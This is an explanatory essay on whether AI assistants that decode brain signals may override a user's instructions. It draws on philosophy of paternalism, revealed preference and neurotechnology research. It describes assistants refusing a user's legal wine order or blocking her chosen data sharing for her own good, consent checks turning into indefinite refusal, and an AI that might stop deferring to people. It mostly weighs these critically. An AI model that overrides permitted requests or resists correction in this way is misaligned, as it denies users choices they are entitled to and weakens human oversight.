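Groll's view allows an assistant to refuse some requests. Bob may refuse surgery, but he can't always insist on having it, because a doctor may have reasons to decline that have nothing to do with his good. He can insist, though, that she not decline purely for his good. Similarly, an assistant could turn down Dana's order because her account is empty or the shop cannot verify her age. A refusal is less harmful because Dana can still walk to the shop, but that does not entitle the assistant to refuse for her own good.

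Groll acknowledges a gap in this argument. He compares two company owners who ban trans fats from the staff canteen for their employees' sake. Eleanor does it although every employee opposes the ban, and Zella does it because her employees have asked her to. Neither owner treats the employees' wishes as settling the matter, but only Eleanor seems to do wrong. Groll's explanation is that she acts partly because she expects her employees to judge badly. Yet people sometimes do judge badly, and others may have good grounds for expecting it. Groll admits that it is hard to say why interfering would still be wrong, and he leaves the question open.

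### Helping people reach their own ends

Sarah Conly, an American philosopher, argues that in many cases it is not wrong to override people for their own good. Her *Against Autonomy* (2012) draws on psychological research into the predictable mistakes that lead people to undermine their own goals, as when someone who wants a long life keeps smoking. Conly thinks the state should compel people when a law would reliably help them get what they themselves want most, with acceptable drawbacks, and she favours banning cigarettes for this reason.

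The errors that Nisbett and Wilson documented give Conly's argument some support, because people who misunderstand why they choose may also repeat bad choices. But her argument supports laws against well-studied dangers better than it supports a refusal based on a brain signal. Researchers know how smoking harms people who want to live long, but an assistant can't tell from an error response which of Dana's goals, if any, the wine would frustrate. Conly also expects a restriction to work, and this one may not, because Dana can buy her wine elsewhere. Her argument would be stronger for a housebound user who has said for years that he wants to stop drinking and who gets all his alcohol through the assistant.

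The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein try to correct similar mistakes without taking options away. Their *nudges* change how choices are presented, for example by putting healthy food at eye level in a canteen or enrolling staff in a pension they can opt out of. Thaler and Sunstein aim to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". An assistant could do the same without overriding anyone by listing an alcohol-free wine first and the ordinary bottles just below it.

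Critics object that nudges often work without people noticing, or by exploiting habits such as sticking with the default. The objection would be more serious for an assistant that decodes brain signals, since it could time the nudge for when its user was least likely to resist. Disclosure might answer part of the objection without making the nudge much less effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well after researchers told people that it was meant to influence their choice.

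Thaler and Sunstein's standard also requires a judgement by the person, and neither a craving nor a feeling of dread is a judgement. Designers who instead relied on what Dana would judge if she were calm and well informed would be applying their own theory of her, even if they called it her standard. The encyclopedia quotes one definition that explicitly makes this substitution, describing the goal as the choices a person would make "under idealised conditions".

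### Berlin's warning about the "true self"

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative freedom, which people have when nobody stops them from doing what they want, from positive freedom, which they have when they govern themselves. Positive freedom worried him because it makes it easy to divide a person into a higher self and a lower one. Anyone who claims to speak for the higher self can then coerce the actual person and call the result her freedom. Berlin accepted that coercing people might sometimes do them good, but he objected to pretending that it isn't coercion because their true selves wanted it all along.

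Lavazza (2018) argues in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* that if people come to regard one pattern of brain activity as superior to another, those with more knowledge or better tools could try to make "the right neuronal activation prevail in everyone".

An assistant that its user can switch off is much less dangerous than a government with the same idea. But its makers could also describe refusing Dana's request as obeying the real Dana. Brain data make this more persuasive, because a recording seems to show what she is really like. Yet her brain produces the craving, the request and any later regret, and nothing in the recording shows that one is more truly hers than the others. Somebody has to decide which of them counts, and in doing so decides how she should live.

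Even if Berlin's warning is right, people's choices may not always match what they prefer. In *Respect for what?*, Grill argues that respecting a person's will means respecting both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. Someone who accepts this has a reason to care about a mismatch between what Dana orders and what she would prefer. The safest response is to tell her about the mismatch, because she can then decide whether to follow the preference.

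### Does loyalty mean obeying people or benefiting them?

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose that AI models that interpret brain activity should have duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to the user, similar to those of a *fiduciary*. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to put another person's interests first. To build these duties into the technology, one model would decode the brain signals and suggest actions, and a second, the *guardian model*, would check each suggestion and block or redirect any that breached the duties. They have not tested this design on users.

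The main example is a robotic arm for someone paralysed in all four limbs. The decoder might detect the brain preparing a reach before the person is aware of intending one. The system could use that activity to help the arm respond smoothly once the conscious intention appears, but it would not start a movement "based solely on preconscious signals". It would also regularly compare its readings of unconscious activity with what the person consciously did next. If the two diverged, it would recalibrate and give priority to conscious control.

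Under this rule, an assistant could not buy wine just because it had detected a craving. Dana's second case is harder because the signal counts against something she consciously requested. The rule limits only what the system may start, so it would not keep the assistant from blocking her request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise this danger and describe an assistant that refuses to share a user's brain data with a recipient it rates as untrustworthy, even though the user has decided that the benefits are worth the risk.

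To prevent this, they recommend warnings and what they call *dynamic consent*. The system pauses if it detects confusion or pressure, explains or asks questions, and goes ahead once the user shows genuine understanding. This safeguard depends heavily on who decides what counts as genuine. If the assistant could keep classifying Dana as confused, the pause could become an indefinite refusal.

Human fiduciaries differ in how far they defer to the people they serve. A lawyer may advise a client against a settlement but must let the client accept it, whereas a trustee often has to use her own judgement about when to pay out money. In the proposal by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the duty of loyalty mainly forbids putting profit or a third party's interests ahead of the user's welfare. It would stop an assistant from using Dana's craving to time an offer from a wine merchant who pays the assistant's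 maker. Mill similarly thought that alcohol sellers' interest in encouraging drunkenness was a real evil that justified regulating them.

Loyalty in this sense determines whose interests the assistant serves, but not who decides what those interests are. The proposal addresses that second question under the duty of care, which includes supporting the user's capacity to make informed decisions. On that definition, obeying an informed instruction is part of caring for the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede, however, that it is hard to define a person's best interest without unduly restricting her autonomy.

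Companies already face this choice with assistants that rely only on what users tell them. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to point out briefly when a conversation seemed to conflict with a user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked its model to care about people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, but generally to favour the autonomy of someone asking for help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves. Either approach would allow an assistant to voice a concern about Dana's wine and then buy it.

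### What a signal can justify in Dana's second case

Only some possible causes of Dana's error response bear on whether the order is really her choice. If she saw the wrong bottle on the screen, she is like the man with the arsenic. If she winced at the price, she knows what she is ordering but has mixed feelings about it. Since the signal could mean either, a soft paternalist may check which it is.

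The assistant should check whether the order is what she intended, for example by reading back the name and price of the bottle. Asking whether she ought to be drinking would question the wisdom of her choice instead. Mill would allow that question as advice, but an error response gives the assistant no particular reason to ask it.

Feinberg argues that the stronger the presumption against a choice, the longer and stricter the check should be. He thinks a man about to chop off his own hand should be held back until a tribunal has evidence that he is calm, competent and free. Adults order wine every day, so Dana's request creates no such presumption, and the brain signal alone justifies only a few seconds' delay. A request for a lethal dose of a drug would justify a much longer delay, even without a decoder.

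Even brief checks can steer Dana's choices. If error responses accompany her orders for salad as often as her orders for wine, but the assistant queries only the wine, its questions reflect somebody's opinion about drinking rather than the signal. If the questions come so often that she gives up ordering, they amount to a refusal. Dana should therefore be able to turn the checks off, and an assistant that kept them on for her own good would be overriding her again.

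## The case for going by what a person chooses

Economists have traditionally inferred what people want from what they choose rather than from what they say. If Dana tells everyone she loves the gym but spends every evening at home, an economist would normally conclude that she prefers being at home. An assistant built on this idea would rely on her purchases and cancellations over what she says about herself, and might not need a brain decoder.

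### What a set of choices reveals

Economists call this approach *revealed preference*. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, and it relies on a mathematical result about consistent choices.

Suppose Dana can spend Thursday evening at the gym, on a walk or at home, and she picks the gym. If her choices are consistent, she will also pick the gym when she can't go for a walk, because losing an option she had turned down should make no difference. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that a person's choices are consistent in this way across every set of options if and only if they fit a ranking from which the person always takes the highest option available.

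Suppose Dana picks the gym from all three options but stays at home when she can choose only between the gym and home. No ranking fits both choices, because the first requires the gym to rank above home and the second requires the reverse. Consistency is a demanding condition even in this small example. Of the 24 ways to choose one option from each pair and one from the full set, only six fit a ranking.

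When a person's choices are inconsistent, the outcome can depend on how someone asks. If the assistant offers Dana the gym, a walk or staying home all at once, she goes to the gym. If it first offers a walk, which she declines, and then offers the gym or staying home, she stays home.

Inconsistent choices are not always mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor has learned something about the friend from the new option.

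A ranking can fit a person's choices even if she has no such ranking in mind, just as it can fit a robot's. To conclude that the ranking that fits Dana's choices shows what she wants, economists have to assume that it matches the one in her mind. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who consistently picks what he likes least, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. His choices fit a ranking perfectly, but that ranking is the reverse of what he prefers.

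### "Mindless" economics and its critics

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, the Princeton economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argued that brain data can neither support nor refute an economic model of choice, partly because economics and brain science have different subjects. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2006), they imagine finding that drug addicts' purchases fit a consistent ranking. They say it would be absurd to conclude from this that the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion, does not exist, because brain science is not about whether purchases are consistent. They think it equally absurd to reject an economic model because of evidence from the brain.

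They also pose a dilemma for anyone who proposes a new model based on such evidence. If the model predicts different choices from the old one, economists can test it against choices and don't need the brain data. If it predicts the same choices, the change adds nothing. By this reasoning, a brain reading that shows dread either helps to predict Dana's cancellations, which the assistant can observe anyway, or is of no use.

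Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) also quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's argument about welfare. They held that standard economics takes people's preferences as given, whereas welfare judgements based on brain data amount to recommending that people change their preferences or that someone in authority intervene. On this point they are close to opponents of paternalism, although they infer a person's preferences from her choices.

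Neuroeconomists, who use brain research to study economic decisions, mostly reply that the dilemma ignores practical limits. Clithero, Tankersley and Huettel (2008), in *Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, accept that choices could in principle test any economic model. But researchers could not observe every relevant choice by people who are angry, depressed, elated or short of sleep, and brain data can suggest which choices to study.

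In *The case for mindful economics*, the behavioural economist Camerer describes a study of how much people dislike bets with unknown odds. He and his colleagues estimated this dislike from people's choices and found that those with less of it had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. They extended the trend to zero activity and predicted a score of 0.85 for patients with damage to that area. The patients' choices later gave 0.82. According to Camerer, before the scans nobody had thought of testing such patients. Gul and Pesendorfer could still point out that it took the patients' choices to confirm the prediction.

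Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, object to the idea that economics is only about choices. Archaeologists study pots as evidence of how people lived, and economists can likewise treat choices as evidence of preferences. They can also accept new kinds of evidence as instruments improve. But Dietrich and List don't want brain science to replace explanations based on beliefs and preferences, which they think explain behaviour better than descriptions of brain processes would.

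Noahpinion also rejects the case for mindless economics in principle, but conceded in 2015 that neuroscience had not obviously contributed much to economics.

The dilemma is less persuasive for an assistant than for an economist who wants to predict sales. Two accounts of Dana might predict the same cancellations while differing on whether she wants to go to the gym. Gul and Pesendorfer would call that difference meaningless, but an assistant trying to help her needs to know which account is right. Camerer compares economists who assume choices always match true preferences to ostriches with their heads in the sand.

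### Why choices look better than words, and where they mislead

The main advantage of choices over statements is that people usually have to give something up to make them. Someone who buys a ticket and crosses town gives up money and an evening, while someone who politely says "I'd love to come" gives up nothing. An assistant can weaken this advantage by making choices easy. If Dana can cancel a session with one sentence and no fee, she gives up hardly more by booking or cancelling than she would by making a remark.

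A choice also reveals a preference only among the options on offer. If the only class Dana can book starts at six in the morning, cancelling it shows at most that she would rather sleep than attend that class. Some preferences never appear in a choice because the outcome depends on other people. For example, Dana might love to exercise with a friend who never has time. Past choices are a poor guide to new options, as Camerer points out about new products.

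Habit can lead people to make choices they don't want. American tourists in London often look left before they step off the kerb, as they would at home, and some get hit by cars coming from the right. Gul and Pesendorfer fit this into standard economics by assuming that crossing only when no car is coming is not one of the tourist's options. Camerer finds this strained, since nothing stops the tourist from looking right. He prefers the psychologists' explanation, that looking left is an automatic response that takes effort to override, because it also explains why people improve with practice and do worse when tired or distracted.

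Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect. Dietrich and List explain a trip to Starbucks by a preference for coffee and a belief that the office has none. If the office did have coffee, the trip is no evidence that the person prefers to drink it at Starbucks. Dana may cancel because she wrongly believes that everyone else in the class is fitter.

An assistant faces a further problem when it has arranged the choice itself. Rubinstein and Salant analyse people who choose from lists, including those who take the first satisfactory item. If Dana chooses wine this way and finds both the Rioja and the Merlot satisfactory, she buys whichever the assistant lists first. An assistant that recorded a taste for Rioja and kept listing it first would accumulate evidence of a preference that it had created. Rubinstein and Salant recommend considering the order as well as the choice. The assistant could also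 vary the order to see whether Dana's purchases change with it.

### The same behaviour, opposite goals

The assistant could correct for these errors if it knew how Dana's choices depart from what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the assistant cannot learn this from her behaviour alone.

One model describes a person by two components. The *reward function*, R, scores every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both components from it.

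Suppose that Dana always stays at home when she could go to the gym. At least three accounts fit:

| What Dana wants | How she acts on it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To stay at home (home +1, gym −1) | Picks the option with the highest score | Stays at home |
| To go to the gym (home −1, gym +1) | Picks the option with the lowest score | Stays at home |
| Neither (home 0, gym 0) | Stays at home whatever the scores | Stays at home |

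The second account reverses both components of the first, and the two reversals cancel out. Let −p be the planner that treats any set of wants as p would treat their opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R). Every account of any person's goals therefore has a counterpart with the opposite goals and identical behaviour. More observation would not show which account is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

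The observer can't rule out the second, perverse account by choosing the simplest one, because it is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write out the account, and reversing both components adds very little to that program. A realistic account of Dana would probably be longer than any in the table, because it would have to specify her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann support that claim with examples but do not prove it. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic account is very short.

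The first account follows revealed preference. It is simple because it assumes Dana wanted to do everything she did, including her mistakes. But as Armstrong and Mindermann note, failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that a person wanted to fail.

People often agree when they judge what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. One such assumption might be that people rarely aim for the opposite of what they want. Believers in first-person authority would add that sincere reports are usually right. Interpreting a person's words requires an assumption of this kind as much as interpreting their choices does, because speaking is also behaviour. An observer could in theory suppose that Dana always reports the opposite of what she wants.

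### Would brain data break the tie?

The proof covers only outward behaviour, so a recording of what happens between wanting and acting could rule out some explanations that the proof can't. Clithero and colleagues give the example of two shoppers who buy the same sale item, one because it is a tempting bargain and the other to avoid regretting a missed chance. Their brain activity probably differs. Similarly, evidence that Dana weighs up the evening before she cancels would count against the third account, in which she stays at home whatever she wants.

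Deciding between the first two accounts is harder, because someone has to say which brain activity is the want and which is the interference. Suppose one signal is strong whenever Dana stays at home. It could measure how much she wants to be there, or an aversion that keeps her from going where she wants. If the signal had long matched people's considered wants, that would favour the first reading. But researchers could establish that match only from what people said or chose, and they would have to assume that the signal means the same thing for Dana. Brain data can therefore rule out some explanations, but interpreting the data still requires an assumption about what counts as wanting.

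### Dana cancels the gym

In Dana's third case, booking a gym session and cancelling it are both choices, though the cancellations look like a reason for the assistant to stop booking. On Monday Dana picks the gym over an evening at home, and on Thursday she reverses that choice, so no single ranking fits. An economist could make her choices consistent by treating a session three days away and a session tonight as different options, but that would not show whether the assistant should follow her Monday choice or her Thursday one.

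The dread that the decoder detects does not settle whether she wants to go, either. If dread is equally likely in both cases, detecting it does not change the odds.

The assistant could learn more by offering alternatives such as a swim, a later class or a session with a friend. If she cancels the classes but turns up for the swim, she was probably avoiding the class rather than exercise. If she cancels everything, even when she has agreed to a cancellation fee, it becomes more likely that she doesn't want to go, although strong enough dread could also make her cancel.

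Until then the assistant should book and cancel when she asks. Refusing either instruction would be an override, and following both does little harm as long as cancelling is free. Since she has cancelled every session so far, the assistant has good reason to mention this and ask whether she would like to try something else. If she says she wants to keep the Thursday class, the assistant should book it again.

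## The case for letting brain signals correct what a person says

An assistant that relies on Dana's words and choices will often have too little information. She talks to it a few times a day and leaves out details she hasn't thought about. She may also describe the person she would like to be, such as someone who enjoys the gym. Her choices depend on the options in front of her and on habits she might prefer to lose. People who favour neural evidence argue that brain signals avoid several of these problems. A headset can record all day without interrupting her, and it can pick up a reaction before she has time to make it more flattering.

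They can add that people already trust instruments over sincere reports. A pilot flying through cloud may feel certain that the plane is level when it is banking, so pilots learn to trust the instruments. If a decoder were right more often than Dana about some of the things she wants, an assistant that believed her instead would be relying on the worse evidence. This is plausible because people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments sincerely gave the wrong reasons for their choices.

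The comparison is limited, because the instruments help a pilot reach a destination that someone else has chosen. A person also can't easily take back a signal that is hard to fake. If the assistant misunderstands a sentence, Dana can rephrase it, but she can't change a craving to make it clearer.

### Filling a gap, breaking a tie or defeating an instruction

Suppose Dana asks for "a bottle of red", and the assistant uses her brain's reactions to earlier bottles to pick one. The signal fills in a detail she left open. If she asks for "the usual" after buying Rioja and Merlot equally often, a reaction that favours Rioja could break the tie. Neither of these uses is an override, but it would be one if she asked for Rioja and the assistant refused to buy it because of a signal.

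A decoder can be accurate enough to help choose between two equally likely options but far too inaccurate to override an instruction. Suppose its readings are right 80 per cent of the time. When Rioja and Merlot are equally likely, a reading in favour of Rioja raises its probability from 50 to 80 per cent. But if Dana's request makes it 95 per cent likely that she wants Rioja, a contrary reading lowers that only to about 83 per cent. The decoder would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time for its reading to outweigh her request. This calculation treats the request only as evidence of what she wants, and Groll would object that it is also a decision.

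### What brain activity adds to people's own reports

The best individual evidence that brain activity can reveal something people don't report comes from research on persuasion. In *Predicting Persuasion-Induced Behavior Change from the Brain*, Falk, Berkman and colleagues (2010) used fMRI to scan people while they watched public service announcements about sunscreen. The 20 participants were mostly students, and none used sunscreen every day, according to Medical Xpress (2010). The researchers had decided in advance to look at part of the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. Activity there correlated at 0.49 with the change in people's sunscreen use over the following week.

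A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between people. With only 20 participants, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.77. Later studies make a fluke less likely. *Modulating the neural bases of persuasion* (Vezich, Katzman and colleagues, 2016) found the relationship again with sunscreen. *Brain Activity in Self- and Value-Related Regions in Response to Online Antismoking Messages Predicts Behavior Change* (Cooper, Tompson and colleagues, 2015) found that smokers whose medial prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to antismoking messages cut down more. The brain data predicted differences between smokers that traditional measures had missed. A review, *Harnessing Neuroimaging to Reduce Socioeconomic Disparities in Chronic Disease*, concludes that brain activity can sometimes predict behaviour change better than self-reports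 do.

These studies predict what people will do, which may differ from what they want. Two smokers might both say they intend to quit, and a scan might correctly predict that only one will cut down. The other may want to quit just as much but find it harder. An assistant that took her scan as proof that she wanted to keep smoking would stop helping her when she most needed it. The research also relies in places on what people say. *Time-evolving dynamics in brain networks forecast responses to health messaging* followed 45 smokers for a month and used their own reports of how much they smoked.

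An assistant that shops for someone would need to predict particular choices, which Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) attempted in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*. According to TheJournal.ie, participants looked at pictures of 100 snacks in an fMRI scanner without choosing any, then chose between the snacks in 50 pairs. A model trained on 48 of those choices then predicted the other two. Its predictions were significantly better than guessing for more than half of the participants, and TheJournal.ie gives a success rate of 68.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

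Smith and colleagues suggest using brain responses to predict choices where data on choices are missing or limited. Their method could not easily show that someone had chosen the wrong snack, because it learned what the brain responses meant from the person's choices. Participants also rated how much they liked each snack, and an assistant could ask for ratings like those without using a scanner.

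### Forecasting a market is different from knowing a person

Brian Knutson's group at Stanford has produced the most striking comparisons between brain activity and behaviour. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) used small groups of people in a scanner to forecast the choices of larger groups online. They used 37 people deciding whether to fund crowdfunding projects to forecast the choices of 2,956 people online, and 40 people deciding whether to watch videos to forecast the choices of 992.

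The laboratory group's choices explained about 10 per cent of the variation in how popular the crowdfunding projects were online, while their brain activity explained 25 per cent. For videos, the figures were 0.5 and 22 per cent. In both experiments, activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted online popularity. This small structure deep in the brain is active early in a decision, when something excites or attracts a person. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped predict what each participant would choose, but not what would be popular online.

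Genevsky and colleagues explain this by splitting the value that person *i* sees in option *o* into two parts:

*U*(*i*, *o*) = *V*(shared, *o*) + *V*(own, *i*, *o*)

A person's response to an option reflects both its appeal to almost everybody and the person's own tastes and circumstances. Individual tastes tend to cancel out in a large market, so the shared appeal matters most there. Activity in the nucleus accumbens seems to track this shared appeal, since participants resembled each other more in that region than in the medial prefrontal cortex. Their choices also reflected their individual tastes, so they predicted strangers' responses less well than the nucleus accumbens activity did.

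An assistant's job is to serve those individual tastes. Dana doesn't want the wine with the broadest appeal if she dislikes it. When brain activity outperforms behaviour in these experiments, it is at predicting what other people will choose, which gives no reason to think the 37 participants chose badly for themselves.

The same caution applies to several related findings, all of which concern groups. *When Brain Beats Behavior* used group brain activity to forecast crowdfunding results and cites similar work on song downloads and advertising. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, a group's brain activity forecast the next day's share price movements, but the group's choices did not. *Health news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity* (Doré, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) found a brain pattern associated with how widely the public shared an article,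 beyond what self-reports could explain.

### Teaching a robot with error responses

Some engineers use brain reactions to train machines rather than to predict choices. They rely on *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score, or reward. Somebody has to define the reward. If the software is rewarded only for finishing a task, it may never finish by chance and so never learn, but a more detailed reward takes a lot of work to write.

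*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses error responses, which engineers call *error-related potentials*, to train a robot. A decoder estimates the probability *p* that two seconds of EEG contain an error response. The software converts this into a reward of 1 − *p*, so a 20 per cent chance of an error response gives a reward of 0.8. It combines this with a reward for the task itself, which includes penalties for hitting obstacles. The robot's control program then adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the combined reward.

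The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red can and put it down elsewhere without hitting nearby objects. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of test runs, compared with none when it had the task reward alone and 54 per cent when it had a detailed reward written by engineers. The decoder was right between 70 and 90 per cent of the time for most people, so even a fairly noisy signal was useful.

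But Kim and colleagues trained the simulated arm by replaying EEG from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, and nobody watched the simulated arm itself. They also judged the arm's movements against a path they had fixed in advance. The experiment shows that error responses can help a robot learn a task, but it couldn't show that the robot had learned what those 12 people wanted.

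### Learning from slower signals

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues at Tufts University tried the same general idea with fNIRS, which responds more slowly than EEG. They recorded 25 people watching or controlling a robot arm and two simple video games. Decoders then estimated from the recordings how well the robot or game character was performing. Their average F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 67 per cent for separating good performance from bad and 46 per cent for three levels of performance. Adding a small amount of data from each user raised these scores by 17 and 41 per cent respectively.

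*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) describes using brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot to pick up and place a cube. The researchers fed the brain signal into the learning process at three points. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to choose which past attempts the software studied most gave a modest improvement. It helped most when it adjusted the software's *Q-values*, its estimates of how much reward will eventually follow from an action. The gains shrank when the researchers corrupted the decoder's output, which is good evidence that they came from the brain signal.

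It is less clear whose judgement the robot learned. The researchers labelled each action by comparing it with what well-trained software would have done. If a participant preferred a slow, careful movement to an efficient one, the label would not reflect that preference. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not match what participants really thought, and recommend finding more direct ways to capture preferences. A decoder trained on the designers' idea of good performance would be a poor basis for telling Dana that she is wrong about what she wants.

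### Revising an answer until the user seems satisfied

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects EEG to a language model and an image generator. The researchers hope to help people who find it hard to speak or type, such as those with the paralysing disease ALS, but the EEG data came from ten healthy people.

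Each participant read 130 written requests, looked at an image made for each one, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. A decoder learned to predict the answer from the two seconds of EEG just before the button press, and it was right 81 per cent of the time.

The system generates an image and estimates from the viewer's EEG how likely they are to be satisfied. If the probability is at least 50 per cent, it keeps the image. Otherwise, a language model compares the image with the original request, identifies what is wrong and writes a better prompt for the image generator. The cycle can repeat up to five times. The EEG determines only whether to try again, and the language model uses the person's written request to work out what to change.

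Five people judged the results. The share of satisfactory images rose from 65 per cent at the first attempt to 92 per cent at the end with GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3 to 28 per cent with an older model, Stable Diffusion XL. But Zhang and colleagues compared the final images with the first attempts, not with images from a system that revised every image regardless of the EEG. They argue that the steady improvement from round to round shows that the brain signal was guiding the process. A language model that kept checking images against the request might produce the same improvement without any EEG, so it is unclear how much the brain signal contributed.

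The decoder's training also limits what we can learn from it about conflicts between brain signals and self-reports. Participants rated each image twice, and the researchers excluded any trial in which the two ratings differed, because uncertain reactions are harder to decode. This is reasonable for building a working decoder, but it removes the cases in which people were unsure or changed their minds, which are where a brain signal would be most likely to improve on someone's word.

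### Neural Value Alignment

An error response usually doesn't show what the person objected to. In August 2026, researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and at Microsoft Research Asia published Neural Value Alignment, a method that narrows this down. It starts from the fact that the same action can serve different goals. KAIST explains that someone who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to somebody else. A thirsty person could reach for a bottle instead of a cup.

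The method relies on two kinds of *prediction error*, the brain's response when something differs from what it expected. A *reward prediction error* appears when the AI has misunderstood the person's goal. A *state prediction error* appears when the AI has the right goal but pursues it in an unexpected way. New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* gives the example of someone who asks a robot for a drink, meaning water. Bringing coffee would cause a reward prediction error, while filling a glass at the tap instead of fetching the bottle nearby would cause a state prediction error.

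The researchers recorded EEG while people watched an AI perform tasks. They found distinct patterns for wrong goals, wrong methods, and both together, and trained a decoder to recognise them. After a "wrong method" response, the AI keeps its estimate of the person's goal and changes its method. After a "wrong goal" response, it re-estimates what the person wants.

The researchers tested how well an AI could adapt in simulations where the person's goal suddenly changed or some of the brain feedback was missing. An AI that used both signals adapted faster than one that used either signal alone or only watched behaviour. New Atlas points out that nobody has yet shown a robot doing this with a real person moving around a home, where EEG would be noisier.

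This could make an error response more useful to Dana's assistant. Suppose the assistant reads back her wine order and detects a "wrong method" response. She probably still wants the wine but may object to the shop or the delivery time. A "wrong goal" response would suggest a problem with the wine itself, but the assistant still wouldn't know whether she wants a different bottle or none. The decoder would also have to recognise pleasant surprises, since neuroscientists also count better-than-expected results as reward prediction errors.

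Even so, the method is designed to correct the AI's misunderstandings, not the user's instructions. In New Atlas's example, the person asked for something to drink and the robot brought coffee, so it did what they asked, and the brain signal supplied a detail they had left out. If they had asked for coffee and then reacted badly when it arrived, the signal alone wouldn't show that the robot should have brought water, because they might have changed their mind or the coffee might have been cold.

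### Brain data for value learning

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a more ambitious use of brain data in *value learning*, where AI systems learn what people value. Someone who answers questions on a computer for half an hour produces fairly little text, but a brain recording from the same half hour might contain much more information. Armstrong and Mindermann identified the problem that many sets of goals fit a person's behaviour, and the recording could help to rule some of them out.

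Brain data could also make feedback more detailed. A person can easily rate an AI's answer out of ten, but few people would want to rate separately how funny, exciting, disgusting and embarrassing it was. If a decoder could estimate those reactions, an AI would learn more from each answer.

The proposal has not been developed in detail. Its supporters would first have to work out which signals correspond to which reactions, probably by comparing recordings with what people say they feel. It is unclear whether the result would be better than asking for more detailed ratings. Some proposed AI systems accept correction because they are unsure what people want, and one objection is that such a system might no longer have a reason to defer to people if brain data let it predict them very accurately.

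### Could a signal defeat an instruction?

The evidence supports using brain signals to fill gaps, at least in laboratories and simulations. It also gives some support to using them to break ties, because a signal that is only somewhat better than chance can help when nothing else favours either option. None of these experiments tested whether an assistant should follow a brain signal over an instruction the person meant. The persuasion studies come closest because they found information that people's reports had missed, but they used it to predict behaviour.

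In a direct test, people would give an assistant instructions with real consequences. When a decoder's reading of their brain signals conflicted with an instruction, the assistant would follow the instruction in a random half of these cases and the decoder in the rest. Later, when people were calm and knew how things had turned out, they would say how satisfied they were with each result. The researchers could not treat a lack of complaints as approval, since people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted faces they had not chosen.

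If people were consistently happier when the assistant had followed the decoder, that would be evidence for letting brain signals override some instructions. But the test would still rely on what people said about the results. It would show that the decoder could predict when Dana would later regret a request, and she could then decide whether she wanted the assistant to act on those predictions. Zhang and colleagues also want systems like theirs to support deliberate human decisions rather than replace them.

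## Overrides that a person has authorised in advance

If a decoder could predict which orders Dana will regret, she could tell her assistant in advance to refuse them. This would be a middle position between never letting a brain signal override an instruction and letting any sufficiently accurate signal do so. The assistant's authority to refuse would come from Dana's earlier instruction. The decoder would show only that the condition she set has been met, much as a clock shows hotel staff when to make a wake-up call a guest requested.

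Opponents of paternalism could accept this override, since Dana chose the rule herself, much as Zella's employees asked for the ban on trans fats in Groll's example. But Dana will be objecting when the assistant refuses her, so anyone defending the override has to explain why her earlier choice should count for more than her present objection.

### Ulysses and his crew

An *advance authorisation* of this kind is also called a *Ulysses contract*, after the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one who begs for release.

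Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* explains why the crew may ignore Ulysses if he says he has changed his mind. He gave the order to guard against exactly that change. The crew don't have to judge what is good for him, because his order already covers the situation.

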